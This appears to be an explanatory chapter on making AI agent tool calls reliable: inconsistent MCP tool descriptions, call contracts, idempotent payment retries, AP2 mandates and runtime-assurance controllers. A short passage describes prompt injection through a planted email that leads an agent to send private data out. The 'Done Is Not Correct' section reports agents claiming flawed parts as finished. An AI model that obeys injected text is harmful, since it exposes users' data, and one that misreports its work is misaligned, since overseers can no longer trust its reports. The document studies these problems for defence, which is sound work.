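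Even accurate hints describe only one tool at a time. Searching a mailbox may be harmless until the same agent also has a tool that can send data out. The maintainers cite the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker who plants instructions in one email or calendar entry may get the agent to read private data and send it away. The payment tool could provide the way to communicate externally, since a payment reference is a text field that goes to an outsider.

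### When the description and the code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions are wrong. They treat a tool as a pair T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can see (name, input schema and description) and C is the code. The tool is inconsistent if

DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

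Φ stands for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on the environment. The subscript "claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The first condition requires the described and actual purposes to match exactly, so a tool that does less than its description is also inconsistent. The second only requires the description to cover every effect that occurs. Violating it amounts to having an unlisted effect, except that the effects are described in a paragraph of English instead of a PDDL effect list.

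Shi and colleagues divide the first condition into four kinds of mismatch and the second into three, and illustrate them all with a tool for finding files:

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
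| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

Of 19,200 tools collected from 2,214 public servers written in Python, 2,170 had no description. Among the 17,030 that could be checked, 1,907 had descriptions inconsistent with their code, which is 11.2% of those checked and 9.93% of all the tools. About three quarters of these cases were mismatched functions, and the rest were undeclared side effects. The most common kind was the overclaimed function, at 35.4%.

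About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases, perhaps because a developer's habits carry over from one tool to the next. Still, 35% of servers had at least one inconsistent tool. An agent connected to five of these servers at random would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of being offered at least one such tool, although people presumably don't pick servers at random.

Some of the real examples are only puzzling, such as a tool described as a weather forecast that looks up exchange rates. Others matter more, such as a tool that is supposed to convert PDF files on the user's computer but uploads them to an outside service, and one that is supposed to echo a message but also adds a secret key to it.

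The example closest to the supplier payment is a tool that submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the tool prompts the user for explicit approval before sending an order, but the code contains no prompt and submits the order at once. A manager might well approve a plan more readily because of the safeguard described. The July 2026 version of MCP gives servers a standard way to request confirmation during a call, but the server's code still has to use it. A client that wants confirmation should therefore ask for it before making the call.

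#### How accurate the 9.93% is

A language model made these judgments, so they need checking too. For each tool, the detector collects the main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and the code are consistent and, in a separate query, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third query decides.

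The wording made a large difference. On 400 real tools that people had labeled by hand, asking only the first question identified just 47% of the inconsistent ones. Asking only the second identified all of them, but 21% of the alarms were false. The full procedure had a *precision* of 96.0% (the share of its alarms that were right) and a *recall* of 97.5% (the share of inconsistent tools it found).

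The detector's precision should hold for the whole collection, but its recall doesn't carry over. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools the detector had flagged as inconsistent and 200 it had cleared. In the whole collection, cleared tools are eight times as common as flagged ones, so each missed case in the sample stands for many more. The people who labeled the sample found that the detector was wrong about 8 of the flagged tools and 5 of the cleared ones. At those rates, about 1,830 of the 1,907 flagged tools in the collection are inconsistent, and so are about 380 of the 15,123 cleared ones. Recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the tools checked would be inconsistent. Five misses are few to extrapolate from, and the number missed in the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870. The published share of inconsistent tools is more likely too low than too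 high.

The detector also reads code without running it. If send_payment passes the request to a bank, the detector does not check the bank's software, so a description can match the server's code and still be wrong about what happens to the money.

### Faulty descriptions and which tools agents choose

An earlier snapshot covers more servers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 public servers as they stood in March 2025 and sorted the faults in their tool descriptions into 18 types. The following are the most relevant to a reviewer:

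| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning of a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No account of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Behavior in the code that the description omits | 931 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |
| Described behavior that doesn't exist | 572 |

The third and fifth rows correspond roughly to a missing precondition and a missing effect. A wrong parameter meaning can be worse than either. If the description gives the amount in dollars but the code treats it as cents, a call meant to pay the supplier $200 pays $2, and the input schema accepts it because 200 is a number either way.

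These counts are rough because GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already dated when the paper appeared, identified the faults by comparing each description with its code. The most common fault, with 7,894 cases, is a tool name that other tools share, such as read_file. A shared name can confuse a model, but it doesn't misdescribe the tool.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions affect which tool a model picks. In each of ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, they rewrote one server's descriptions to remove the faults and left its code unchanged. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The advantage was greatest for vague requests such as "Read file".

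This is encouraging for developers who document their tools carefully, but it also gives others a reason to exaggerate. The model can't see the code, so a false description would probably attract as many calls as an equally clear, accurate one. That may partly explain why overclaiming is the most common inconsistency, although Shi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to ordinary causes such as outdated documentation.

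### ToolGate and contracts on replies

If descriptions are unreliable, software can check each call against a contract. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, write the contract for a tool t as

{P} t {Q},

a notation from Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct. P is the precondition and Q the *postcondition*, which must hold afterward. ToolGate doesn't prove anything about the tool's code. It tests P and Q each time the agent makes a call, using a record S of the facts it has accepted so far:

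1. ToolGate looks up candidate tools for the agent's current need and drops every tool whose precondition P is false in S.
2. The agent calls one of the remaining tools, which returns a reply r.
3. ToolGate tests whether Q(S, r) is true and the reply is well formed.
4. If so, it updates S with the reply. If not, it discards the reply and leaves S as it was.

For send_payment, P might require that S contains a verified supplier and a balance of at least 200 dollars. Q might require that the reply has the status "sent", a transaction number and the right amount.

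ToolGate's postcondition takes only the record and the reply as inputs, so it describes a message, whereas a PDDL effect describes the world. "Verified" in ToolGate therefore means that a reply had the expected content. If the tool returns "sent" for a transfer that never leaves the bank, the reply passes and ToolGate records the supplier as paid. If the money does go out but the reply lacks a transaction number, ToolGate discards the reply and its record still shows the supplier as unpaid, so an agent working from that record might pay again.

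Liu and colleagues tested the checks on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real MCP servers. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the average success rates were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| Without the precondition check | 52.5% |
| Without the postcondition check | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |
| Best competing method | 51.5% |

ToolGate's contracts help an agent finish its tasks, and checking postconditions on replies helped more than checking preconditions. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of attempted calls. The precondition check stopped 17.6%, most often because the model had made up a value such as an identifier. The postcondition check rejected another 11.8%, about half of them for empty replies.

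The two kinds of rejection differ greatly in safety. A failed precondition stops the tool from running, whereas a postcondition is checked after the tool has run, so discarding the reply does not undo the tool's effects. This matters little for a search, which can be repeated, but a good deal for a payment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static, so the results provide little evidence about tools whose surroundings change between calls.

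### Contract2Tool and learned contracts

Somebody also has to write the contracts, which is a lot of work for a large collection of tools. Babu and Iyer had language models infer them instead. A contract in their system has four parts,

c = (R, E, ρ, k),

where R is the set of facts the tool needs, E the set it produces, ρ a risk label (low, medium or high) and k an optional cost. The evidence for a contract can be the tool's name, its schema, its documentation, or *traces*, which record the state of the task before and after a call.

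At each step, a filter uses the contracts to find the tool that leads from the current state toward the goal, and hides the rest from the agent. In the test, four models attempted 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a set of 100 tools.

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five best keyword matches | 62.0% | 4,482 |
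| One, chosen with hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
| One, chosen with learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

The learned contracts were almost as reliable as the hand-written ones. The difference was about four runs in 408, all with the same model.

These contracts came from both documentation and traces. With documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool in only 84.1% of steps and showed no tools in 7.8%. With traces added, it showed the right tool at every step. In a typical mistake, the documentation for a calendar search described the result as a list of events, so the models listed that as the effect. The next tool needed the identifier of one particular event, but the contract didn't list the identifier as something the search supplies. A trace shows the identifier appearing after the call.

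The success rate measures whether a contract leads the agent to the next tool, which is an easier standard than telling a reviewer everything the tool does. Only 77% of the best model's contracts matched the hand-written ones exactly, though some of the differences were harmless. The risk labels were weaker, averaging 67% accuracy across the models with full documentation, no better than with just a name and a description. Babu and Iyer recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things. The learned risk labels aren't accurate enough to decide which tools to review.

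The test conditions were also favorable. All 100 tools were synthetic and their execution was simulated, so no call failed because of an expired password or a server that was down. The traces came mostly from successful runs, which show what a tool produces but give little evidence of what it requires, because a requirement becomes visible when a call fails for lack of it. Learning a robot skill's preconditions only from successful demonstrations has the same weakness.

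The fixed vocabulary is the more serious limit for an auditor. Contract2Tool rejects any fact outside a predefined list as invalid. As with the spilled cup, a contract can't include an effect that the list has no term for, however many traces there are. The set E also holds only facts that a tool produces, with no equivalent of a PDDL action's delete effects, so a learned contract for send_payment would leave out the drop in the balance too.

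### StateMirror and checks on the live workspace

ToolGate tests a precondition against its own record, which may be out of date. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests preconditions against the real environment just before the call. It deals with coding agents, which fix software by reading files, editing them and running commands. An agent that proposes to run reproduce.py, for example, assumes that the file exists in the current folder, and a program can check whether it does.

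Let φ(a) be the set of assumptions behind an action a, and let ψ(p, s) be the result of checking assumption p in the workspace s. The set of false assumptions is

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }.

StateMirror works out an action's assumptions from the text of the command and any Python code it runs, then checks each one without changing anything. If an assumption is false, it returns a warning that names it. If a check is inconclusive, it lets the action pass. It uses no language model, and the median check takes 1.5 milliseconds.

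Shan and colleagues found at least one false assumption in 44% of 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. Over 85% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders or the names of Python modules and functions, which are easy to look up. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps.

On 2,508 labeled actions, StateMirror's precision was 94.0% and its recall 72.2%. Most of its misses were assumptions it had failed to extract from the command. The best of three language models in the same role had a precision of 69.4% and a recall of 53.5%, and took a median of about 18 seconds. The models had only a summary of the workspace, so the comparison mainly shows the value of inspecting the workspace directly.

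Shan and colleagues then let StateMirror block faulty actions in 79 tasks where it had found one. By preventing failed calls, the blocking cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without it. The agent had apparently been able to recover from most of the failed calls anyway.

All of this concerns preconditions. A clean-up script that exists and imports the right modules passes, even if it deletes the wrong folder.

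Software could run a similar check on the supplier payment by looking up the invoice and the balance immediately before each call, provided the bank offers a way to read them. In the plan for ten payments from a balance of 200 dollars, the check would allow the first payment and stop the rest. It would not reveal a transfer fee, or code that copies the supplier's bank details to somebody else.

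## Tool calls with unclear outcomes: a payment worked through

Looking up the invoice and the balance can stop a bad payment before the call. Once the call has gone out, the agent depends on the reply, and sometimes no reply comes. Suppose a manager has approved send-payment(supplier, 200 dollars), both preconditions hold, and the agent calls send_payment. The payment might then go like this:

| Time | At the bank | What the agent receives |
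|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request arrives | Nothing |
| 3 s | The bank takes 200 dollars from the account | Nothing, because the connection has dropped |
| 30 s | The transfer waits for processing | A timeout error |
| Next day | The transfer settles, meaning the money reaches the supplier's bank | Nothing more |

The agent would have received the same error if the request had never reached the bank. It should resend the payment in that case, but not in the case above.

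### When the reply and the world differ

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by its action a, its reply r, and the states S and S′ of the world before and after it. A tool is *atomic* if r faithfully reports the change from S to S′, so that every action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. They list four ways in which real tools fall short of this:

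| Failure | What happens to the 200-dollar payment |
|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The bank pays, but the reply doesn't reach the agent in time |
| Delayed visibility | The bank pays, but its list of transfers doesn't show the payment yet |
| Partial success | The bank pays, but the server doesn't mark the invoice as paid, and may still return a success code |
| Stale conflict | A colleague changes the invoice after the agent has read it, and the server rejects the payment |

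Delayed visibility interferes with the obvious remedy for a timeout, which is to look up whether the payment went through. Many systems keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a lookup right after the payment may reach an old copy.

After a partial success, a check that a payment record exists would pass even if the record lacked the invoice number. A stale conflict means the call did fail, but the agent should not just repeat it. It has to read the invoice again first, because the colleague may have changed the invoice by paying it.

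Contracts on replies, such as ToolGate's, don't settle any of this, because after a timeout there is no reply to test.

### What blind retries cost

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments of 200 dollars, 1% of them time out, and half of the timed-out payments still go through. Software that repeats every timed-out call pays 50 suppliers twice, which costs an extra 10,000 dollars, while software that never repeats one leaves 50 suppliers unpaid. A more capable model wouldn't do better from the error alone, because all 100 errors look the same.

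At these rates, a company that pays 20 suppliers a week and retries without checking whether the first payment went through would make about five double payments a year. Robots can usually retry with less care. A second try at pick-up(A) does little harm, because the hand can't hold A twice.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but paying 200 dollars is not. An *idempotency key* makes a payment request safe to repeat. The client attaches a unique value to the request, and the server stores this value with the result. If another request arrives with the same value, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again.

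Payment companies have used such keys for years under various names. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common format for the web. Their document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and is still a work in progress. It recommends random keys and allows the server to store a fingerprint of each request's content as well. For a server that does this, the draft's rules come to the following:

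| Second request | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| Same key and content, first request finished | Return a result consistent with the first |
| Same key and content, first request still running | Return a conflict error, after which the client can try again |
| Same key, different content | Return an error and not pay |
| New key | Treat it as a new payment |

Jena and colleagues add that a client can't assume a server will respect the key unless the client knows this beforehand. If the server ignores the key, a retry will make the payment a second time.

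*Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe, gives developers stricter instructions. After a timeout, they should retry with the same key and parameters, but only within 24 hours of the original request. If they still don't know the outcome by then, they should stop retrying, even with a new key, and look up what happened. If they can't find out, they should contact Stripe before repeating the payment.

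A reply can also leave the outcome unclear. Stripe tells developers to treat error 500, a general server failure, as "indeterminate", because the payment may have gone through anyway. Retrying with the same key is safe but doesn't reveal the outcome, since the server only returns the stored error. The developer has to look for the payment, which is easier if the original request included an identifier from their company's records.

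Keys also expire. Chargebee, a billing service, recognizes a repeated key for 30 minutes, and Lead Bank does so for 48 hours. Stripe may remove a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a request that reuses the key as new. If an agent's run stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday morning, a retry with the original key could pay the supplier a second time.

#### Who should create the key

Reusing the right key is harder when an agent makes the payment. Stripe's SDKs can create keys automatically when they retry within a single call. But an agent that receives a timeout may call send_payment again, and the server's code would then start a separate request with a new key. For retries across separate calls, Stripe tells developers to create their own key, store it, and send it with every attempt.

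The send_payment definition has no field for a key, and MCP's idempotentHint only indicates whether a call is safe to repeat. The software that carries out the plan could create a random key when the manager approves the step, store it with the step, and attach it to every attempt. Each approval would then have one key, however many times the agent calls the tool.

### Two payments that are meant to be identical

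Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key instead of drawing it at random:

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time interval).

The hash function turns these four items into a short key. The last item might be the current ten-minute interval, so the same payment gets the same key throughout those ten minutes.

Suppose the supplier has sent two invoices for 200 dollars each, and the manager approves both. The tool takes only a supplier and an amount, so the two calls have the same content. If they fall in the same interval, they also have the same key, so the server pays the first and returns the stored result for the second. The agent receives "sent" twice, but only 200 dollars leave the account.

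If the calls are t minutes apart and each interval lasts B minutes, with t less than B, they share a key with probability 1 − t/B. The opposite mistake is to give a retry a new key. When an agent repeats a timed-out call t minutes later, this happens with probability t/B, and the agent may pay twice.

| Length of interval | Two intended payments 4 minutes apart share a key | A repeated call 1 minute later gets a new key |
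|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0.07% |

Longer intervals prevent double payments but block more of the payments the manager wanted. The last column applies when software computes the key again, for instance after a restart. It doesn't apply to retries within the researchers' own software, which passes the original key with every attempt.

An invoice number in the content would solve the problem of the two invoices, and the plan needs one as well. A PDDL state is a set of facts, so two debts of 200 dollars to the same supplier become the single fact owed(supplier, 200 dollars). Once the first payment has made paid(supplier, 200 dollars) true, an effect check on the second payment would pass before the agent had sent it.

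### Compensating actions

If two payments have gone out, software can offset one of them but can't erase it. The offsetting step is called a *compensating action*, such as a cancellation before the transfer settles or a refund afterward. This may restore the balance, but the bank may keep its fee, and the supplier still has the details that came with the payment.

A compensating action is also a tool call whose outcome can be unclear. If a refund request times out and the agent repeats it, the supplier may refund 400 dollars. The payment company Checkout.com therefore accepts idempotency keys for refunds, voids and cancellations as well as payments, according to its documentation page *Idempotency* (2025).

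Compensating too early is also a mistake. Suppose an agent repeats a timed-out payment, assumes that both attempts went through, and asks for a refund. If only one did, the refund leaves the supplier unpaid.

Software that doesn't compensate for a failed step can block a legitimate payment. insumermodel's blog post *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine* describes a reported bug in sample code for the Agent Payments Protocol (explained at the end of this section). The merchant's software marked a payment token as used before it asked the payment company to settle. If settlement failed, the software didn't reverse the mark, so it rejected the buyer's next attempt even though no money had moved.

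### Checking before trying again

Another approach is to check the current state before each retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put a *wrapper*, a layer of code, between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper runs a verifier, which reads the state without changing it and returns true, false or unknown. The wrapper repeats the action only if the verifier returns false.

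They tested it on two simulated office tasks, using Gemini Flash-Lite, and reported the results in August 2026. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The comparison version retried directly after an error and used no idempotency keys. Both versions could retry once. They ran each combination of task, version and fault level 25 times, with three levels of simulated faults, for a total of 300 runs. At the highest level, the probability of a timeout was 35% and the probability of delayed visibility was 25%.

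| Task and fault level | Duplicates, direct retry | Duplicates, check first | Success, direct retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

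Checking first reduced duplicates in all six comparisons, and by more than 50 percentage points at the highest fault level. The rates are uncertain because each cell has only 25 runs. An observed rate of 20% means five runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting, but its tests give p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at the low and medium fault levels, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain in task success is significant only for the customer task at the highest fault level.

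The wrapper also added keys, which the comparison version didn't use, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of the keys.

The wrapper reached 100% success on the customer task even though 20% of runs had duplicate messages and the agent was supposed to send exactly one. The paper's formal success condition covers only the customer's status and activation time, so an extra message is an unlisted effect. A company that measured only success would have missed the duplicates.

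#### Checking without retrying

In a separate set of runs on the customer task at the medium fault level, the researchers compared three versions:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry directly | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check produces most of the benefit and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. The two columns add up to 100% in every row, which suggests that any duplicate counted as a failure. That scoring would favor a version that never retries. The result also comes from a single task, so it doesn't establish that retries are useless. For a payment, never retrying means a person has to deal with every transfer that actually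 failed.

#### The last attempt goes unchecked

The published algorithm has a flaw that shows up when it handles the 200-dollar payment with one retry:

1. The wrapper sends the payment with its key.
2. It looks at the reply. A clear success or failure ends the procedure. After a timeout, it waits briefly and runs the verifier.
3. If the verifier finds the payment, the wrapper reports success.
4. If the verifier returns unknown, the wrapper goes on to the next round. With one retry there is no next round, so it reports failure.
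5. If the verifier finds no payment, the wrapper sends it again with the same key. The rounds are now used up, so it reports failure without looking at the second reply.

In both of the last two cases, the supplier may have the money even though the agent has a report of failure. Allowing more retries doesn't help, because the wrapper never checks whether the last one succeeded.

The false report wouldn't lower the success rates in the table, which depend on the final state of the simulated world. But an agent that receives "failure" may call the tool again, which could explain some of the remaining duplicates. The version whose wrapper never retries supports this explanation, since about 20% of its runs still had duplicates, presumably because the model repeated the call.

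A better wrapper would check once more after the last attempt and return "unknown" if the outcome is still unclear. A person could then look into these payments, which would be manageable with at most 100 in 10,000.

Checks and keys can also each prevent duplicate payments that the other would miss. Suppose the check misses 5 of the 50 payments that went through because the bank's records are delayed. A wrapper without keys pays those five twice, but a server that recognizes the key returns the stored result instead. If the key has expired, the check will usually find the payment, because by then the bank's records have had time to update.

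### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Agents also make the opposite mistake of reporting success when the work is wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured this in computer-aided design (CAD). Agents wrote code for 13 mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, and software measured each part against its specification. Four models each attempted every part three times, which gave 156 attempts for each way of working.

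It reports two rates with different denominators. The *silent-failure rate* is a share of all attempts:

Pr[the part is a valid solid, the agent claims it is done, and at least one check fails].

*Claim precision* is the share of claims that are correct:

Pr[all checks pass | the agent claims the part is done].

In the first way of working, the agent wrote the code once and saw no measurements. In the second, it could revise the code, and the software accepted a claim only after showing the agent measurements of the final version.

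| | No measurements | Measurements before the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 153 of 156 | 126 of 156 |
| Claim precision | 98 of 153 (64%) | 121 of 126 (96%) |
| Silent failures | 22 of 156 (14.1%) | 5 of 156 (3.2%) |

Without measurements, 55 claims were wrong, but only 22 count as silent failures. In the other 33 cases, the code didn't produce a valid solid, which the user would soon notice. A payment that is reported as "sent" with a transaction number but never reaches the supplier resembles the silent failures. A reply without a transaction number resembles the other 33 cases.

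The timing of the claim seems to matter more than the measurements. In another test, agents received the same measurements but could change the code and claim success before seeing the new results. Claim precision was only 68%, and there were 14 silent failures instead of 5. The difference in precision is much clearer than the difference in silent failures, which is marginal (p = 0.056). Some of these runs also took place three months after the runs they were compared with.

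An agent that measures its work may still not report it honestly. One agent saw that a hole in its part was 15 millimeters deep instead of 30, mentioned this in its final reply, and still reported that it was done. Rodrigues and colleagues also had to correct their own checks. Stricter checks changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail, and 17 of those 18 were silent failures.

The exact rates shouldn't be applied to payments. The four models are no longer the strongest, and 13 of the 31 silent failures in the main comparison came from an L-shaped bracket whose specified depth could be read two ways. Excluding the bracket, the silent-failure rate still falls from 11.1% without measurements to 1.4% with them.

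Similarly, the agent may report "paid" only if a lookup made after its last call finds the payment in the bank's records. This is harder than measuring a CAD part because the bank's records may lag. As with the bracket, if "pay 200 dollars" could mean 200 before or after a fee, no lookup can determine which the manager meant.

### Payment mandates

An idempotency key links payment attempts to one another but not to what the manager approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, links a payment to its approval through *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what a user authorizes. Version 0.2 appeared in April 2026. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2 covers purchases from merchants, so suppose the 200 dollars are for printer paper.

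AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate, one for the merchant and one for the companies that handle the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, and a closed mandate covers one finished order.

| | Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | Payment Mandate, for the payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Allowed merchants, acceptable items and quantities | Allowed payees and payment methods, range of amounts, dates |
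| Closed | One order, signed by the merchant | One payee, amount and payment method for that order |

A closed Payment Mandate specifies which account or card to charge, which the plan step left open. It has no field for bank fees and doesn't limit what the merchant does with the buyer's data.

#### The checkout hash

When the agent has put together an order, the merchant signs a record of it, J, called the checkout. Both closed mandates then contain the hash of this record:

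checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(J).

Any change to J almost certainly changes the hash. If the supplier raises the price by one cent after the approval, the mandates no longer match the order, and the merchant has to reject the Checkout Mandate. Likewise, nobody can use the Payment Mandate for the paper to pay for a different order.

The hash would also distinguish two identical purchases. AP2 requires the merchant to use a non-deterministic signature so that outsiders can't guess what is in an order. Two orders for the same paper at the same price therefore have different hashes, while a retry of one order keeps the same hash. A server could use the hash as an idempotency key without the problem that a time-based key has.

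#### Paying while the user is away

If the manager is present, they see the finished order and sign both closed mandates. They do this on a *trusted surface*, a screen whose software doesn't include a language model. If the manager is away, the process has six steps:

1. The agent drafts open mandates. The trusted surface displays them, and the manager signs and leaves.
2. The agent chooses the paper, and the merchant signs the order.
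3. The agent signs closed mandates for this order with its own key. The open mandates contain the matching public key, so no other agent can use them.
4. The company that provides the payment method checks the closed Payment Mandate against the limits in the open one and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandates and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks the token and returns a payment receipt, and the merchant returns a checkout receipt.

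An example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* almost matches the payment to the supplier. The open mandate allows up to 200 dollars, lists a single merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a closed mandate for 199 dollars thirteen seconds after the open mandate is created.

The same page shows how easily units go wrong. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, and its full example correctly gives 20000, but a shorter example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read this number as cents would set a limit of about one dollar.

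In the first mode, the manager approves a fully specified payment. In the second, they approve a set of possible payments, and the agent picks one. The open mandate resembles an abstract plan step, and the closed mandate resembles a refinement of that step. Here, software outside the agent checks that the refinement stays within the limits.

#### Receipts and lost replies

A receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it belongs to and a status, which can only be "Success" or "Error". If the receipt is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, just as after a timeout. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. This prevents a second payment, but the order may remain stuck until somebody finds out what happened.

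The rule works only if something enforces it. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier version of AP2 and pointed out that ordinary retries can present the same mandate more than once, with a valid signature each time. They argue that the receiving side should therefore accept each mandate and mark it as used in a single operation. In their simulation, a verifier that did this and also checked the context of each request took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests per second.

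Version 0.2 puts much of the responsibility on the agent's side. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, should check each closed mandate before signing it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also requires protecting the receipts from changes by the model. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but this rule doesn't oblige them to. A company that relies on AP2 should ask its payment provider whether it rejects them.

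### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A signature shows which key signed a text and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the text describes what the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion in a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2. AP2 protects the mandates once they exist, but not the product data, messages and tool results that the agent used to draft them. If any of these are misleading, the signed mandate can be formally correct and still authorize the wrong purchase.

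This can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the manager wants paper for a large-format printer and asks the agent to spend at most 200 dollars at the usual supplier. The agent drafts an open mandate with that limit, that supplier and a list of acceptable product codes, one of which is for ordinary office paper. The manager reads the amount and the supplier's name, skims the codes and signs. The agent then orders the office paper for 199 dollars, and the order passes every check.

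Aviv and colleagues make the same distinction in their security requirements. They require the companies involved to enforce the limits in an open mandate, but they don't assume that those limits express what the user intended. AP2's own security page treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker, and the limits only as a way to bound the damage if the agent chooses badly. A 200-dollar limit does this well, since the agent can waste at most 200 dollars.

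Having the manager approve the finished order helps, provided they can recognize the product from its description. A merchant who is unsure whether an order fits can also involve the user. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant returns an error for an unresolved constraint, and the user then approves the closed mandates directly. But the supplier has no reason to return an error for an order that matches the signed list. There is little practical experience with any of this so far, and Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment.

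If the manager disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each side approved. AP2 doesn't specify how to decide the dispute. For the printer paper, the evidence would probably favor the supplier, because the manager's signature covers a list that includes the office paper.

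## Limits enforced on controllers and tools while a step runs

The 200-dollar limit in a payment mandate holds even if the agent misunderstands the order, because the software that enforces it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. Engineers put similar limits on robots and on other tools. These limits rule out certain outcomes, or at least make them much less likely, even when the description of a step is wrong, though they don't make the description more accurate.

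### A simple controller that can take over

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a capable but complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to make a safe recovery impossible. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and avionics among the architecture's early uses.

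The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

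The decision module can't wait until the machine reaches the limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at 100 miles per hour it will. Suppose a robot's hand must stay 0.5 m from a person who is standing still, and the simple controller can brake at 1 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 meters, so at distance d the robot can still recover only if

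v² ≤ 2(d − 0.5).

At 1.0 m, the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a practical version of this test. The decision module predicts what happens if the complex controller runs for one more control interval and the safety controller runs from then on. If the system stays safe in that prediction, the complex controller keeps control.

The test works without knowing how the complex controller works, so that controller could be a VLA. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the complex controller. This is an advantage over a symbolic description. If a retrained pick-up(A) grasps the block differently, the decision module still applies the same 0.5 m rule.

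*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the safety controller and the decision module have to run correctly. *S3A* describes a version that moves both to a separate chip. It can also be hard to verify a good safety controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the safety controller.

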